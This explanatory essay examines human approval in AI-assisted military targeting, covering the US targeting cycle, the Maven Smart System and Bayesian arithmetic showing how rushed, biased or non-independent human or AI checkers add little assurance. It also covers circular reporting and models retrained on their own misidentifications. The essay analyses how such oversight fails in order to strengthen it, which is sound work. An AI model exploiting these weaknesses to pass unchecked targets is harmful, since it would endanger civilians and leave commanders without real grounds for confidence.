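# Human Approval in AI-Assisted Military Targeting: Where It Sits and What It Adds

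## How does a target get from detection to strike?

In military targeting, armed forces decide what to attack, check that they are allowed to attack it, and choose a weapon. Intelligence analysts and staff officers long did this work by hand, using photographs, intercepted messages and maps. Software now does a growing share of it. Israel's military has used AI to propose targets in Gaza. Officials cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) said the Pentagon relied on a program called the Maven Smart System to identify priority targets and help choose weapons in the US air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026.

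Militaries usually answer worries about such software by saying that a human approves every strike. In March 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US military operations in the Middle East as commander of US Central Command, said that people always make the final decision on whether to engage a target, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. The commander who makes that decision relies on other people's earlier judgments about what the target is, whether the law allows an attack on it and which weapon would suit.

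A candidate target is a person, object or place that a sensor, analyst or algorithm has flagged but nobody has yet confirmed. A nomination is a proposal by a person or software to attack it. Verification means checking that the target is what the proposer believes it is and that attacking it would be lawful. Approval is the decision to allow the attack, made by someone with the authority to do so.

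### A planned strike, step by step

The fullest public account of the process is American. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018), the most senior officers of the US armed services, set out a six-phase cycle that runs from the commander's objectives to an assessment of the damage. Their *Target Development Standards* (2016) describes who does what within that cycle. The Pentagon has since updated the standards, so some deadlines may have changed, but the Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026) still uses the same six phases.

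In a hypothetical case, a satellite photographs a quarry outside a town. At the edge of the image, a long vehicle that looks like a missile launcher stands half under a shed roof.

At the detection stage, an imagery analyst spots a possible military vehicle, or a computer-vision model marks one in an image. Nobody formally approves anything at this stage, and the object could still be a crane or a decoy.

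**Target development.** Any US command, service or agency may now submit the vehicle as a "target development nomination", which is a request to study it. A targeteer, the specialist who builds target files, opens an electronic folder and fills it with imagery, intercepts and reports. The folder has to establish more than the vehicle's type. As Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy*, explains, the US military defines a target by the function it performs for the adversary, and that function must bear on the commander's objectives. A reviewer who did not build the folder then checks it against the standards. The reviewer either returns it with reasons or adds the vehicle to the candidate target list. (US doctrine reserves the word "candidate" for entries that pass this review; most other writers use it more loosely.)

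**Vetting**, in US usage, is a review of whether the intelligence is accurate. The standard panel is the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (imagery and maps) and the National Security Agency (intercepts). Each checks the folder against its own kind of intelligence and enters one of four votes in a central military database: concur, concur with comments, nonconcur or abstain. The geospatial agency might concur that the vehicle has a launcher's dimensions, while the National Security Agency abstains because it has no intercepts from the quarry. The 2016 standards allow ten working days for a batch of about 20 targets, or 48 hours for an urgent request.

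The two documents differ on how much vetting matters. In 2016 the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that its importance "cannot be overstated" and advised commanders against skipping it. In the 2018 doctrine they made it optional, recommending it for targets with a high risk of mischaracterisation or a possible civilian use. They reasoned that vetting every target would overload the agencies. Under either document the commander may overrule the votes. A target can therefore reach the approval stage without any outside agency having reviewed it.

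**Validation.** Once the target has been identified as a launcher, this step determines whether the force may attack it and whether doing so would serve the plan. A legal adviser makes a recommendation on the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the commander's standing orders on when force is allowed. The validation authority decides. This is the joint force commander or a general or admiral to whom the commander has delegated the job, typically the director of operations. A validated launcher goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if the authority limits how it may be attacked, for example by ruling out cluster munitions. Schools, hospitals and other protected sites go on a separate no-strike list.

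Each headquarters sets a limit on how old the intelligence supporting a target may be. A target that passes the limit should come off the list until staff vet and validate it again. Before then, the 2016 standards call for fresh vetting only when someone has observed a significant change in what the target does. If a missile launcher leaves a shed and a road crew starts parking a crane there, the shed stays on the list until an analyst notices the change or the intelligence passes the age limit.

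**Nomination.** The air component, or another part of the force, now picks the launcher from the validated list and nominates it for attack in a given period. A board merges these nominations into one ranked draft. US doctrine uses "nomination" both for a request to study something and for a request to strike it. In discussions of AI, the word is used more loosely for any target a machine proposes, which may have been detected but not yet vetted or validated.

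**Collateral damage estimate.** A weaponeer works out which munition would destroy the launcher. Trained and certified staff then estimate the harm to people and buildings nearby. The Joint Chiefs of Staff do not allow any decision to be based on casualty estimates alone. If the expected harm exceeds a threshold set for the region, the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

**Legal review.** A lawyer advises at validation, before a particular weapon is under consideration, and a second legal review follows once there is one. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) retells a sequence described by Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*, in which the weaponeer matches munitions to targets and a lawyer then informs the commander of the consequences of the various strikes. The lawyer's role is advisory, and the commander makes the decision.

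**Approval.** The joint force commander approves, rejects or amends the draft list. Planners condense each target folder into a short brief, and the commander normally hears a summary of the resulting plan. The commander may therefore approve a list in which the launcher is one line, and may never see the satellite image. Staff then issue tasking orders to the units that will fly or fire.

In **positive identification**, someone must confirm before the attack that what is in the sights is the approved target. An aircrew or sensor operator does this by eye, or by using the target's electronic emissions or another physical signature. This is the last point at which a person looks at the target itself, and it may come hours or days after the target folder was prepared.

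**Strike and damage assessment.** The crew releases the weapon after receiving the order. Analysts then use new imagery to check whether the weapon hit and make a first estimate of the damage. They do not usually recommend a second strike based on that estimate alone, although a commander may authorise one after a confirmed miss.

### When the launcher moves

Everything so far is deliberate targeting, which planners do ahead of time. Suppose the launcher leaves the quarry the night before the strike and a drone spots it on a road. The force switches to dynamic targeting, a compressed sequence with six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. "Find" means detecting something that might matter. "Fix" means focusing sensors on it until staff have a precise location and a positive identification. They then track the vehicle continuously. If they lose it, they probably have to fix it again.

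The step called "target" combines most of the planned route's paperwork. Operations staff validate the vehicle against the commander's guidance and the law, estimate collateral damage, choose a weapon and obtain approval. The considerations are the same as before, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that staff may know less about a dynamic target before they strike it. The Joint Chiefs expect "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process" when a single aircraft carries both the sensor and the weapon. The US Army also has its own method for brigades and divisions, which the Modern War Institute at West Point describes as decide, detect, deliver, assess.

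NATO orders some of these steps differently from the United States. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) describes a NATO cycle in which staff discover and develop a target, test the intelligence through quality control and validate the target before nominating it. Positive identification comes immediately before weapon release. In the American dynamic sequence, positive identification comes earlier, at the "fix" step, and a further check called combat identification comes just before engagement. The United States also disagrees with NATO's definition of a target. It has entered a formal reservation to *AJP-3.9*, the alliance's targeting doctrine, because the definition includes any area, object or group on which a capability could have an effect, whether or not it performs a function for the enemy. A phrase such as "AI nominates and humans validate" can therefore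 describe different arrangements in different headquarters.

### Advising, choosing and supervising

Software can play two roles in this sequence. A decision-support system informs or recommends while a person makes the decision. An autonomous weapon system, once someone has activated it, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. The Lieber Institute distinguishes the two by whether a person or the system chooses the specific target, and gives the Israeli-made Harpy as an example of an autonomous weapon. An operator can launch a Harpy into an area without knowing where any target is. The munition circles, compares the radar signals it picks up with a stored library of hostile air-defence systems, and dives on a match. People choose the library and decide how close a match has to be, but no person selects the specific radar it strikes.

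A guided missile that flies to coordinates an officer entered is neither of these things, however advanced its guidance, because the officer chose the target.

A second pair of terms describes the person's role. A system with a human in the loop cannot act until someone approves, while one with a human on the loop acts unless someone stops it. If the person is distracted, unsure or out of time, only the second system will strike the target.

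People use both phrases carelessly. Saxton (2026), in *What does "human in the loop" actually mean?*, traces "human in the loop" to machine learning, where it referred to people who label training data and check a model's outputs, and suspects that people now use it about weapons mainly to reassure. In the Modern War Institute article, a retired Army targeting officer seems to confuse the two phrases. He insists that commanders remain the final arbiters of lethal force and calls this "human-on-the-loop" decision-making, but by the usual definition a final arbiter who must say yes is in the loop.

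A decision-support system with a person in the loop can still leave that person very little to do. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* reports, from conversations in May 2026 with Palantir, the data company behind Maven, that once an operator approves a target, the company's software can handle the rest of the chain from sensor to weapon. In one example from a company representative, the software sends a message straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot confirms the engagement by releasing the missile. The operator and the pilot are both in the loop, but how much either can check depends on what they can see and how long they have to look.

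### Where AI enters: the Maven Smart System

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to bring AI to soldiers, mainly to process drone video that analysts had no time to watch. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place. The project produced the Maven Smart System, a software platform that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps did much to shape in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes a 90-day cycle in which soldiers tried the software in an exercise and developers then revised it, with at least 21 companies taking part.

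The platform has since spread beyond one corps, and by March 2026 every US combatant command was using it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the platform has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. A Pentagon memo of 9 March ordered that it become a program of record, meaning a permanent line in the defence budget, and moved it under the Pentagon's chief AI office, which was renamed the Super Intelligence Office in November, according to Newsroom America.

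An operator using Maven Smart System mainly sees a map. The best public description of the system is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. At Central Command in 2024, the platform drew on 179 data sources. Computer-vision models search satellite images and drone video for objects that look like military equipment, and the screen shows each one in a yellow box. According to Vision of Humanity, the models also attach a confidence score. Previously, much of the work was assembling the material. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, estimated that staff had spent about 3 percent of their time on analysis.

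Once a user selects a detected object, the platform also lists aircraft and other assets that could strike it, ranked by factors such as distance, fuel and time to arrive. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result, all on the same screen. Defense One summarizes the platform's functions as generating targets, matching munitions to them and assessing damage. In the quarry example, software can now find the vehicle, supply much of the contents of its target folder, suggest the weapon and help assess the damage.

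Humans still cast the vetting votes, validate and approve targets, and make the first check on the yellow box. CSIS describes analysts as responsible for "reviewing and validating" the labels that the AI generates, which here means confirming that the box really does contain a launcher. In doctrine, validation is a senior officer's review of law and objectives with a lawyer's advice, and an analyst who clicks to accept a label has not done that review. The Army has been preparing a standard eight-hour course for soldiers who will operate the system, according to the U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*.

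Accounts differ on the role of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Maven has used Claude, made by Anthropic. Defense One calls it an add-on that helps people work with the other modules and does not directly recommend targets. CSIS cites a broader description from Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the geospatial agency, who says language models can look for patterns across thousands of detections, help analysts interpret an enemy's intent and help develop courses of action. Batir's work on the program gives his account some weight, and the two descriptions may refer to different tools on the same platform. Still, a model that interprets a cluster of detections for an analyst can influence which of them becomes a target without recommending one.

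Claude's place in this process is uncertain. In 2026 Anthropic refused contract terms that would have allowed "any lawful use" of the model, including in fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

### Twenty people for two thousand

Probasco reports that the 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's time-critical targeting cell, which had more than 2,000 staff. This comparison is often repeated in writing about Maven, and CSIS calls it the most striking public measure of the productivity gain.

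The headcounts are the only figures in the comparison. The study examines how the Army built the software, drawing on interviews between June 2023 and February 2024 and a visit to one development exercise. It does not specify whether "match" refers to targets per day, minutes per target or something else, and it gives no error rate for either cell. The Scarlet Dragon units fired at practice targets, while the 2003 cell was fighting a war. The staff counts may not be comparable either, since one covers the people in a cell and the other covers everyone who supported one. It seems safe to conclude that far fewer people can now move a target through the process in an exercise, but the headcounts don't show whether they choose targets as well. CSIS writes that the system can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour, but gives no accuracy figures to support the claim. The March memo, as reported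 by Bloomberg (2026), lists rigorous testing and evaluation standards among the things that formal program status would make possible.

Army leaders also aim for units to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" on the battlefield in one hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as decisions to choose one. That is one decision every 3.6 seconds. If a cell of 20 people split the work evenly and each decided alone, they would each have 72 seconds per target. Probasco does not say how anyone would judge the quality of those decisions, or whether vetting and validation would have to fit inside the hour. Under the 2016 standards, vetting about 20 targets could take the intelligence agencies ten working days.

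## Why does a human check of a machine's nomination raise confidence?

An analyst who reviews a machine's nominations can make it more likely that the targets a commander approves are real. How much more likely depends on how often the analyst also accepts the wrong objects. People use "confidence" to mean three different things, and a check can raise one without changing the others.

### Probability, feeling and grounds

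Confidence can mean the probability that a target is what the nomination says it is. An analyst might, for example, give a 90 percent chance that a vehicle in a quarry is a missile launcher. Image-recognition software gives the same kind of estimate when it scores its detections. Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, in *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, explain that the last step of the network turns its raw outputs into numbers between 0 and 1, which operators can read as the probability that a given type of target is in the image. That reading depends on new images resembling those in the training set. A model trained on summer photographs of vehicles in the open is likely to make mistakes about half-hidden vehicles in winter, and its scores may not drop when it does.

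"Confidence" can also mean how sure someone feels, which is only loosely related to how often they are right. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence describes an experiment in which eight horse-race handicappers predicted winners using increasing amounts of information. As the information increased, three became less accurate, two became more accurate and three stayed the same, but all eight grew steadily more confident. Their confidence matched their accuracy when they had five items of information, but with more they were overconfident.

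A machine's opinion can have a similar effect. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents classified mammograms, then reassessed them after seeing an AI system's output. They changed their classification in 9.7 percent of readings and their confidence in 19.2 percent, usually upwards. No comparison group took a second look without the AI, so rereading may explain part of the rise. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians tended to feel surer when a support system was running (p = .058, just short of the usual statistical threshold), but their confidence was not related to whether its suggestions were right. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, the US Military Academy at West Point tries to prevent this mismatch by training cadets to have "justified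 confidence", meaning that they expect a system to be as accurate as it really is.

Finally, an institution can have grounds for standing behind a decision. The US standards agency NIST defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim has been or will be achieved, and notes that these grounds come from methods that produce credible evidence. A headquarters has such grounds if it can show who examined a target, what material they used and what they concluded. Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’: NGA circulates AI-generated intel, director says* reports that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency now labels its AI-generated products to warn commanders that they have "not been touched by human hands". The label leaves the image unchanged but tells the commander that no person has yet examined it.

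US intelligence agencies' written rules already separate likelihood from confidence. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the office that oversees those agencies, assigns a numerical range to each likelihood term, so "likely" means 55 to 80 percent. It reserves "confidence" for the basis of the judgment: its logic, the amount and quality of the source material, and how well the analyst understands the topic. Analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A research note from the National Intelligence University records that reports that combined them had confused senior readers. An analyst can therefore write that the vehicle is probably a launcher and, in a separate sentence, that confidence is low because the judgment rests on one photograph.

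A commander will probably feel surer of a target when a briefer says that "an analyst has confirmed it". Whether the confirmation makes the target more likely to be real depends on how the analyst decides.

### What a yes is worth

Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, a CIA analyst's account of trials inside the agency, gives it as R = P × L. P is the odds before the evidence, and R is the odds afterwards. L is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose foreign troops move to a border, and an analyst thinks this is twice as likely if war is coming as if it is not. L is then 2/1, and the odds of war double. If the troops were equally likely to move either way, L would be 1/1 and the odds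 would stay the same.

For a check on a nomination, the evidence is the checker's yes:

L = (share of true nominations the checker confirms) ÷ (share of false nominations the checker confirms)

In an invented example, a region contains 1,000 objects that might be missile launchers, and 50 of them are. Before anyone looks, the odds that a given object is a launcher are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. A machine scans them all and flags 90 percent of the launchers and 5 percent of the other objects. On average, that gives 45 true nominations and 47.5 false ones, so about 49 percent of its nominations are right. The machine's likelihood ratio is a respectable 18, but because there are 19 harmless objects for every launcher, even a 5 percent error rate produces about as many false alarms as finds.

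Now a person reviews all 92.5 nominations. This checker confirms 90 percent of the true ones and 10 percent of the false ones, so L is 9, and makes mistakes for reasons unrelated to the machine's. Approval raises the odds that a target is a launcher from roughly even to 8.5 to 1, so about 90 percent of approved targets are launchers. The checker approves 40.5 launchers and 4.75 other objects, and stops 42.75 mistaken strikes.

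The check wrongly rejects 4.5 real launchers, about one in ten of all rejected nominations. It also can't recover the five launchers that the machine never flagged, because the checker never sees them. The only remedy Lowrance and colleagues see for those is for analysts to spot-check the sensor data without cues from the software. Bayes' theorem can't settle whether the tradeoff is worthwhile, because that depends on what a surviving launcher might do and who might be near a wrongly chosen truck.

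The result also depends heavily on how rare the targets are. If only five of the 1,000 objects were launchers, 8 percent of the same machine's nominations would be right, and the same checker would raise that to 45 percent. More than half of the approved targets would still be something else. A commander therefore can't tell how many approved targets are real just from a claim that analysts are "90 percent accurate."

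*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. A disease affects one patient in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70 percent of cases and raise a false alarm for 1 percent of healthy patients. After one positive result, the chance that the patient is ill is 6.5 percent. After two, one from each, it is 83.1 percent, provided that the doctor and the system draw on different evidence.

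In the launcher example, suppose the checker is tired or short of time, approves half of the nominations unread, and examines the other half as carefully as before. The checker then confirms 95 percent of the true nominations and 55 percent of the false ones. L falls to 1.7, and about 62 percent of approved targets are launchers. Examining half of the nominations gives only about a third of the improvement from examining them all, because 23.75 false targets get through in the unread half, compared with about 2.4 in the examined half. If the checker approves everything unread, L is 1 and the share of approved targets that are launchers stays at 49 percent. In each case, the file shows that a human approved every target.

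### When the same image fools both

The 90 percent figure rests on the assumption that the checker's errors are unrelated to the machine's. That is hard to believe if the checker is looking at the same satellite image the machine used.

Suppose that 100 of the 950 harmless objects are decoys, cranes or long tankers that look just like launchers from above. Working from that image, the checker would confirm 90 of the 100 lookalikes, the same rate as for real launchers, but only five of the other 850 objects. That makes 95 out of 950, still 10 percent, so this checker would score as well as the independent one on a test with randomly chosen objects.

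However, the lookalikes that fool the checker also fool the machine, so its false nominations are not random. Suppose 40 of its 47.5 false nominations are lookalikes. The checker confirms 36 of them and almost none of the rest. The approved list then holds 40.5 launchers and 36 other objects, so about 53 percent of it is correct. The checker has examined every nomination conscientiously, but has rejected 4.5 real launchers and raised the share of correct entries by about four percentage points.

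| What the checker does | True nominations confirmed | False nominations confirmed | Likelihood ratio | Approved targets that are real | Launchers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examines all, errors independent of the machine's | 90% | 10% | 9 | 90% | 4.5 |
| Approves half unread, examines the rest | 95% | 55% | 1.7 | 62% | 2.25 |
| Examines all, using the machine's image | 90% | 76% | 1.2 | 53% | 4.5 |
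| Approves all | 100% | 100% | 1 | 49% | 0 |

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, works through the same problem in software security, where one AI model writes code and a related model looks for flaws in it. The formula carries over to targeting. For each harmless object, let b be the chance that the machine flags it and t the chance that the checker would confirm it. Then:

share of harmless objects that pass both = (average b × average t) + covariance of b and t

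The covariance measures how much the machine and the human tend to err on the same objects. In the example, their average error rates are 5 percent and 10 percent, so the first term predicts that 4.75 of the 950 harmless objects will get through. In fact 36 do, and the covariance accounts for the other 31.

Eckhardt and Lee first showed mathematically that separately built programs will fail together if some inputs are hard for all of them. Knight and Leveson then found this in 27 programs that people had written independently, so human teams have the problem too. Ghanem concludes that a checker can be independent only in relation to a particular system. An analyst may be a good check on a system that detects radar signals but a poor one on a system that analyzes photographs.

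Ghanem also proposes measuring how independent the checker's errors are from the machine's, by dividing the rate at which a checker misses the machine's errors by the rate at which the same checker misses errors planted by someone else. A result of 1 means that the two are independent. The checker with the satellite image scores 7.6 (76 percent divided by 10 percent). A headquarters could run the test by slipping known non-targets into the review queue, and would learn more from it than from the analysts' general accuracy.

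Amin and colleagues define overlap as the share of one party's clues that the other already has. An AI system that reads the same X-ray as an expert may be very accurate and still add almost nothing to what the expert knows. Likewise, an expert who reviews a machine's reading of a picture may add almost nothing if the expert has only that picture. People who miss the overlap treat agreement as separate confirmation, and so count one piece of evidence twice.

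### What a check needs in order to tell anyone anything

A human's approval raises confidence in a machine's nomination only if the checker approves a larger share of correct nominations than of incorrect ones. The closer those two shares are, the less the check adds. Four requirements follow from this.

The checker needs information or expertise that the model lacked and that distinguishes a launcher from something that looks like one. The information could be a thermal image from the same night, an intercepted message or a report from someone who has been inside the quarry. Expertise can help even when the checker and the model see the same photograph. An analyst who knows that launchers travel with a command vehicle and a reload truck will notice that the suspected launcher is alone, which the model may never have learned to consider.

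Checkers can lose this advantage if they see the machine's verdict first. Ghanem argues that they are then no longer independent of it, and recommends that they form their own view before reading it. In the experiment reported in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, participants made a decision, saw contrary advice from an AI system and then decided again. They felt surer when they rejected wrong advice than when they made a mistake. When they rightly gave up a wrong answer, they felt no surer than when they made a mistake. Judging first seems to make people sceptical of a machine that disagrees with them, even when it is correct.

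Lack of time can lead a checker to approve half the list unread, but it can also weaken the check less visibly. A hurried analyst may look at every nomination but have time only for the machine's image, which is usually quicker to open than the intercepts and older reports. The check then slides from the top row of the table towards the third.

**The checker needs a real option to refuse.** If a checker cannot say no, or can do so only by accepting consequences that nobody is willing to face, approval was certain in advance and L is 1. How the headquarters treats doubt matters as much. Suppose half of the careful checker's refusals really mean "I can't tell from this", and the headquarters counts those as approvals. The figure drops from 90 percent to 62 percent, just as it would if the checker had left half the list unread. The American vetting procedure at least lets agencies abstain, but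 this is no safeguard if staff then treat an abstention as consent.

A person can check a machine's nomination only if the available evidence can answer the question. In the experiment by Kahn and colleagues, participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip and the shape of the tail. They then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. In some of the harder rounds, the researchers hid one feature completely, so participants could not verify the advice by eye and could only guess or defer to it. The researchers used only the easier rounds to test for automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants.

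Zlotnick describes the same problem in warning of war. Late in a crisis, a large power that only means to frighten its neighbour will move troops to the border just as an invader would. The troop movement then has a likelihood ratio of about 1/1, so it barely helps even a skilled analyst tell a threat from an invasion. In targeting, a photograph can show that a vehicle has the dimensions of a launcher, but it is much weaker evidence that the launcher works, and weaker still that a man walking away from it is a soldier. Passing the photograph to a more senior officer doesn't make it stronger evidence. Age also weakens evidence. Zlotnick notes that a report about what a government intends in January bears less on what it intends in February. Similarly, a picture of a shed taken on Tuesday is weaker evidence about the shed on later days.

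### Could a second sensor do this better?

Under these requirements, the checker does not have to be a person. Ghanem treats this as the strongest objection to the case for human oversight, which shows that independent checking is needed but not who or what should do it.

The objection is right for some questions. Suppose a heat sensor responds to 95 percent of real launchers, because their engines have run recently, and to 5 percent of the machine's false nominations. Its likelihood ratio is 19, about twice that of the good human checker, and fatigue does not affect it. With the sensor alone, about 95 percent of approved targets are real. If the errors of the person who works from the machine's satellite image are unrelated to the sensor's, adding that person's review raises the figure by less than one percentage point and loses about four more real launchers. On these numbers, a commander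 who cares only about whether the object is a launcher should buy the sensor and assign the analyst to other work.

A second algorithm is a less promising check than a second sensor. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists among Maven's results models that detect and classify objects at least as accurately as humans. That accuracy is a reason to use the models to find targets, but it doesn't make one a good check on another, since two accurate models may fail on the same images.

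The evidence so far suggests that people and machines often make mistakes on different images. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) compared how well people and four AI models detected synthetic legal evidence in 999 images. The correlation between any two models' correct answers ran from 0.66 to 0.84, where 1 would mean they were right and wrong on exactly the same images. Between people and any single model it was only 0.26 to 0.34, so a person was a more independent check on a model than another model was. Overhead pictures of vehicles may give different numbers. A low correlation also isn't enough to make a check useful, because someone who answered by tossing a coin would also be wrong on different images from the machine.

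Combining models reduces failures, but by less than it would if their errors were independent. Ghanem cites an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus in which a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut average failures from about 387 to 131. In another, by Nogueira and colleagues, a vote among five versions achieved less than half of the reliability gain that independent errors would have allowed. Buying from several vendors may not solve this, because they train their models on overlapping public data. Ghanem also reports that Goel and colleagues found models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. If that holds for target recognition, better models will make fewer mistakes, but a second model will catch a smaller share of those that remain.

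A fixed rule, such as a program that compares coordinates with the no-strike list, shares none of an image model's weaknesses, but it will pass a clinic that nobody has entered on the list. Ghanem makes the general point that such tools are independent but cover only what someone wrote them to cover. Every automatic check compares an object with a stated property, and none can establish whether that was the right property to check. The heat sensor can confirm that a vehicle is a launcher with a warm engine, but not that the crew is driving it to a surrender point or that friendly troops captured it that morning. A person can consider those possibilities, given the time and some source of information beyond the screen.

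That advantage concerns which questions get asked, so it would remain even if machines became better than people at judging what is in an image. A concern about responsibility, which is part of the institution's grounds for acting, would also remain. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) argues that even if an AI system could perfectly verify its own outputs, high-stakes work would still need someone who understands the content and accepts responsibility for using it. Someone who signs without looking may accept responsibility but does not understand the content.

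## What goes wrong when a system confirms its own nominations?

If a system takes its own earlier output as new evidence, it reports a higher probability, but the target is no more likely to be real. This is circular reporting, in which one piece of information returns by another route and someone counts it as fresh confirmation. Engineers who combine data from several sensors call the fault double counting. *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations* (2019) also uses the names "rumor propagation" and "data incest", and warns that the fault eventually produces overconfident and wrong estimates across a whole network.

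### One detection, counted twice

In the launcher example, the machine's flag had a likelihood ratio of 18 and raised the probability of a launcher to 49 percent, or roughly even odds. Suppose the flag also goes into a regional database of vehicle sightings, and the next day the software searches that database for corroboration. It finds a launcher listed at the same coordinates, treats the listing as a separate source of equal quality, and multiplies the odds by 18 again. The odds become 17 to 1, and the screen shows 94 percent. Counting the flag a third time would give 99.7 percent.

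The list still holds 92.5 nominations, of which 45 are launchers. A commander who trusts the 94 percent figure expects about five mistakes on the list, but there are 47 or 48. The second count raises the probability assigned to true and false nominations alike, so all of them now pass a rule such as "consider anything above 90 percent".

Much real evidence falls between an exact copy and a fully independent report. Two photographs of the quarry, taken an hour apart by the same satellite, show the same shed roof from the same angle, but the shadows have moved. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculate how many independent reports three agreeing reports from one source are worth when each is right 65 percent of the time. The three reports are worth three if their errors are unrelated, 1.7 if the errors have a correlation of 0.3, 1.3 if the correlation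 is 0.6, and one if the reports are exact copies.

The usual remedy, counting each source once, therefore discards real evidence unless the reports are copies, so nobody can weigh a second report properly without knowing how it is related to the first. Shao and colleagues told several language models to count each source once. Two leading models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, followed the instruction almost exactly in all 744 cases where the reports erred independently, and on average their estimates moved further from the correct answer.

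### A detection that returns from another database

People made this mistake before software did, when the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav military supply directorate. In *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*, CIA director Tenet (1999) told Congress that an intelligence officer had only a street address and estimated the building's position from maps, using a land-navigation technique that gives approximate locations. The estimate fell on the embassy, about 300 metres from the real headquarters. An analyst at the government's mapping agency entered this location in a database, and military reviewers then checked the coordinates on the target's data sheet against that entry. The coordinates matched because both came from the same estimate.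 Tenet called this "a circular process".

One intelligence officer, who had come across the nomination by chance, did have independent information. The officer remembered reading that the headquarters stood a block away, and telephoned the task force in Naples three days before the strike. The officer then found supporting evidence but left for training before passing it on. By the time the officer called Naples again, the aircraft was on its way.

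Software can make the copies harder to recognise. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) built a detector that linked 92 percent of lightly edited news reprints to their originals, but none of the 600 versions that three language models had reworded. A platform that uses language models to summarise intelligence reports routinely produces reworded copies.

The same researchers showed AI models false claims about invented people. The small model phi4 accepted 21 percent of them after one report, and 90 percent after three identical copies under different outlets' names. A note explaining that all the copies came from one wire story cut acceptance by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most capable of the four models tested, from 76 percent to zero, but made no significant difference to phi4. A stronger model may therefore be able to discount copied reports if someone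 identifies them.

### An old entry with a new date

Suppose a launcher leaves a shed in March and a road crew moves in, but the shed stays on the target list. In June, as the entry nears its age limit, the software searches for recent reports, finds none that contradicts the entry, and renews it. If no sensor has looked at the shed since March, there would be no contradicting report whether or not the launcher was still there. The lack of one therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it is not evidence either way, but the entry now has a June date based on evidence from March.

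Every database that listed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade still placed it at the site it had left in 1996, some four miles away, although US officials had since visited the new building. Tenet explained that the databases existed to "catalog targets not non-targets", so embassies got little attention. An outdated database entry also figures in the 2026 strike on a school at Minab, in Iran.

### A strike that confirms its own target

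Suppose an aircrew destroys a vehicle that the system flagged as a launcher. New imagery shows a burnt wreck at the right coordinates, and staff log a destroyed launcher. But a burnt tanker truck might look much the same from above, so although the wreck is good evidence that the weapon hit the vehicle, it does little to confirm that the vehicle was a launcher. In *Losing the Loop*, an essay for the US National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) warn that commanders see a strike's effects through the same data systems that informed it, so outcomes are "inferred rather than directly observed".

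If the force struck all 92.5 nominations and logged them this way, its records would show 92.5 destroyed launchers and no errors by the model. Engineers who retrained the model on those records would add 47.5 harmless objects to its examples of launchers, but none of the five launchers it had missed. The new version would probably flag more tankers and cranes, but it would still score well on any test drawn from the same records.

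In *The problem of algorithmic bias in AI-based military decision support systems*, Bode and Bhila (2024) make the general point that a system's biased outputs become data for later decisions unless a review after use catches them. They also cite evidence that people can pick up a system's bias and repeat it after they stop using the system.

### A second model with the same weaknesses

Osborn (2025) reports for the defence site Warrior Maven that US Army Pacific has worked on AI agents that help verify target identifications made by AI. Colonel John Harvey, the command's director of fires, stresses that a person has to train the agent and keep its algorithm up to date. That should keep the agent working, but whether it is an independent check depends on its training data and sensors, which Osborn does not describe. If both models learned from the same photographs, in which someone had mislabelled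 long tankers as launchers, the second model would confirm the first one's misidentification of tankers.

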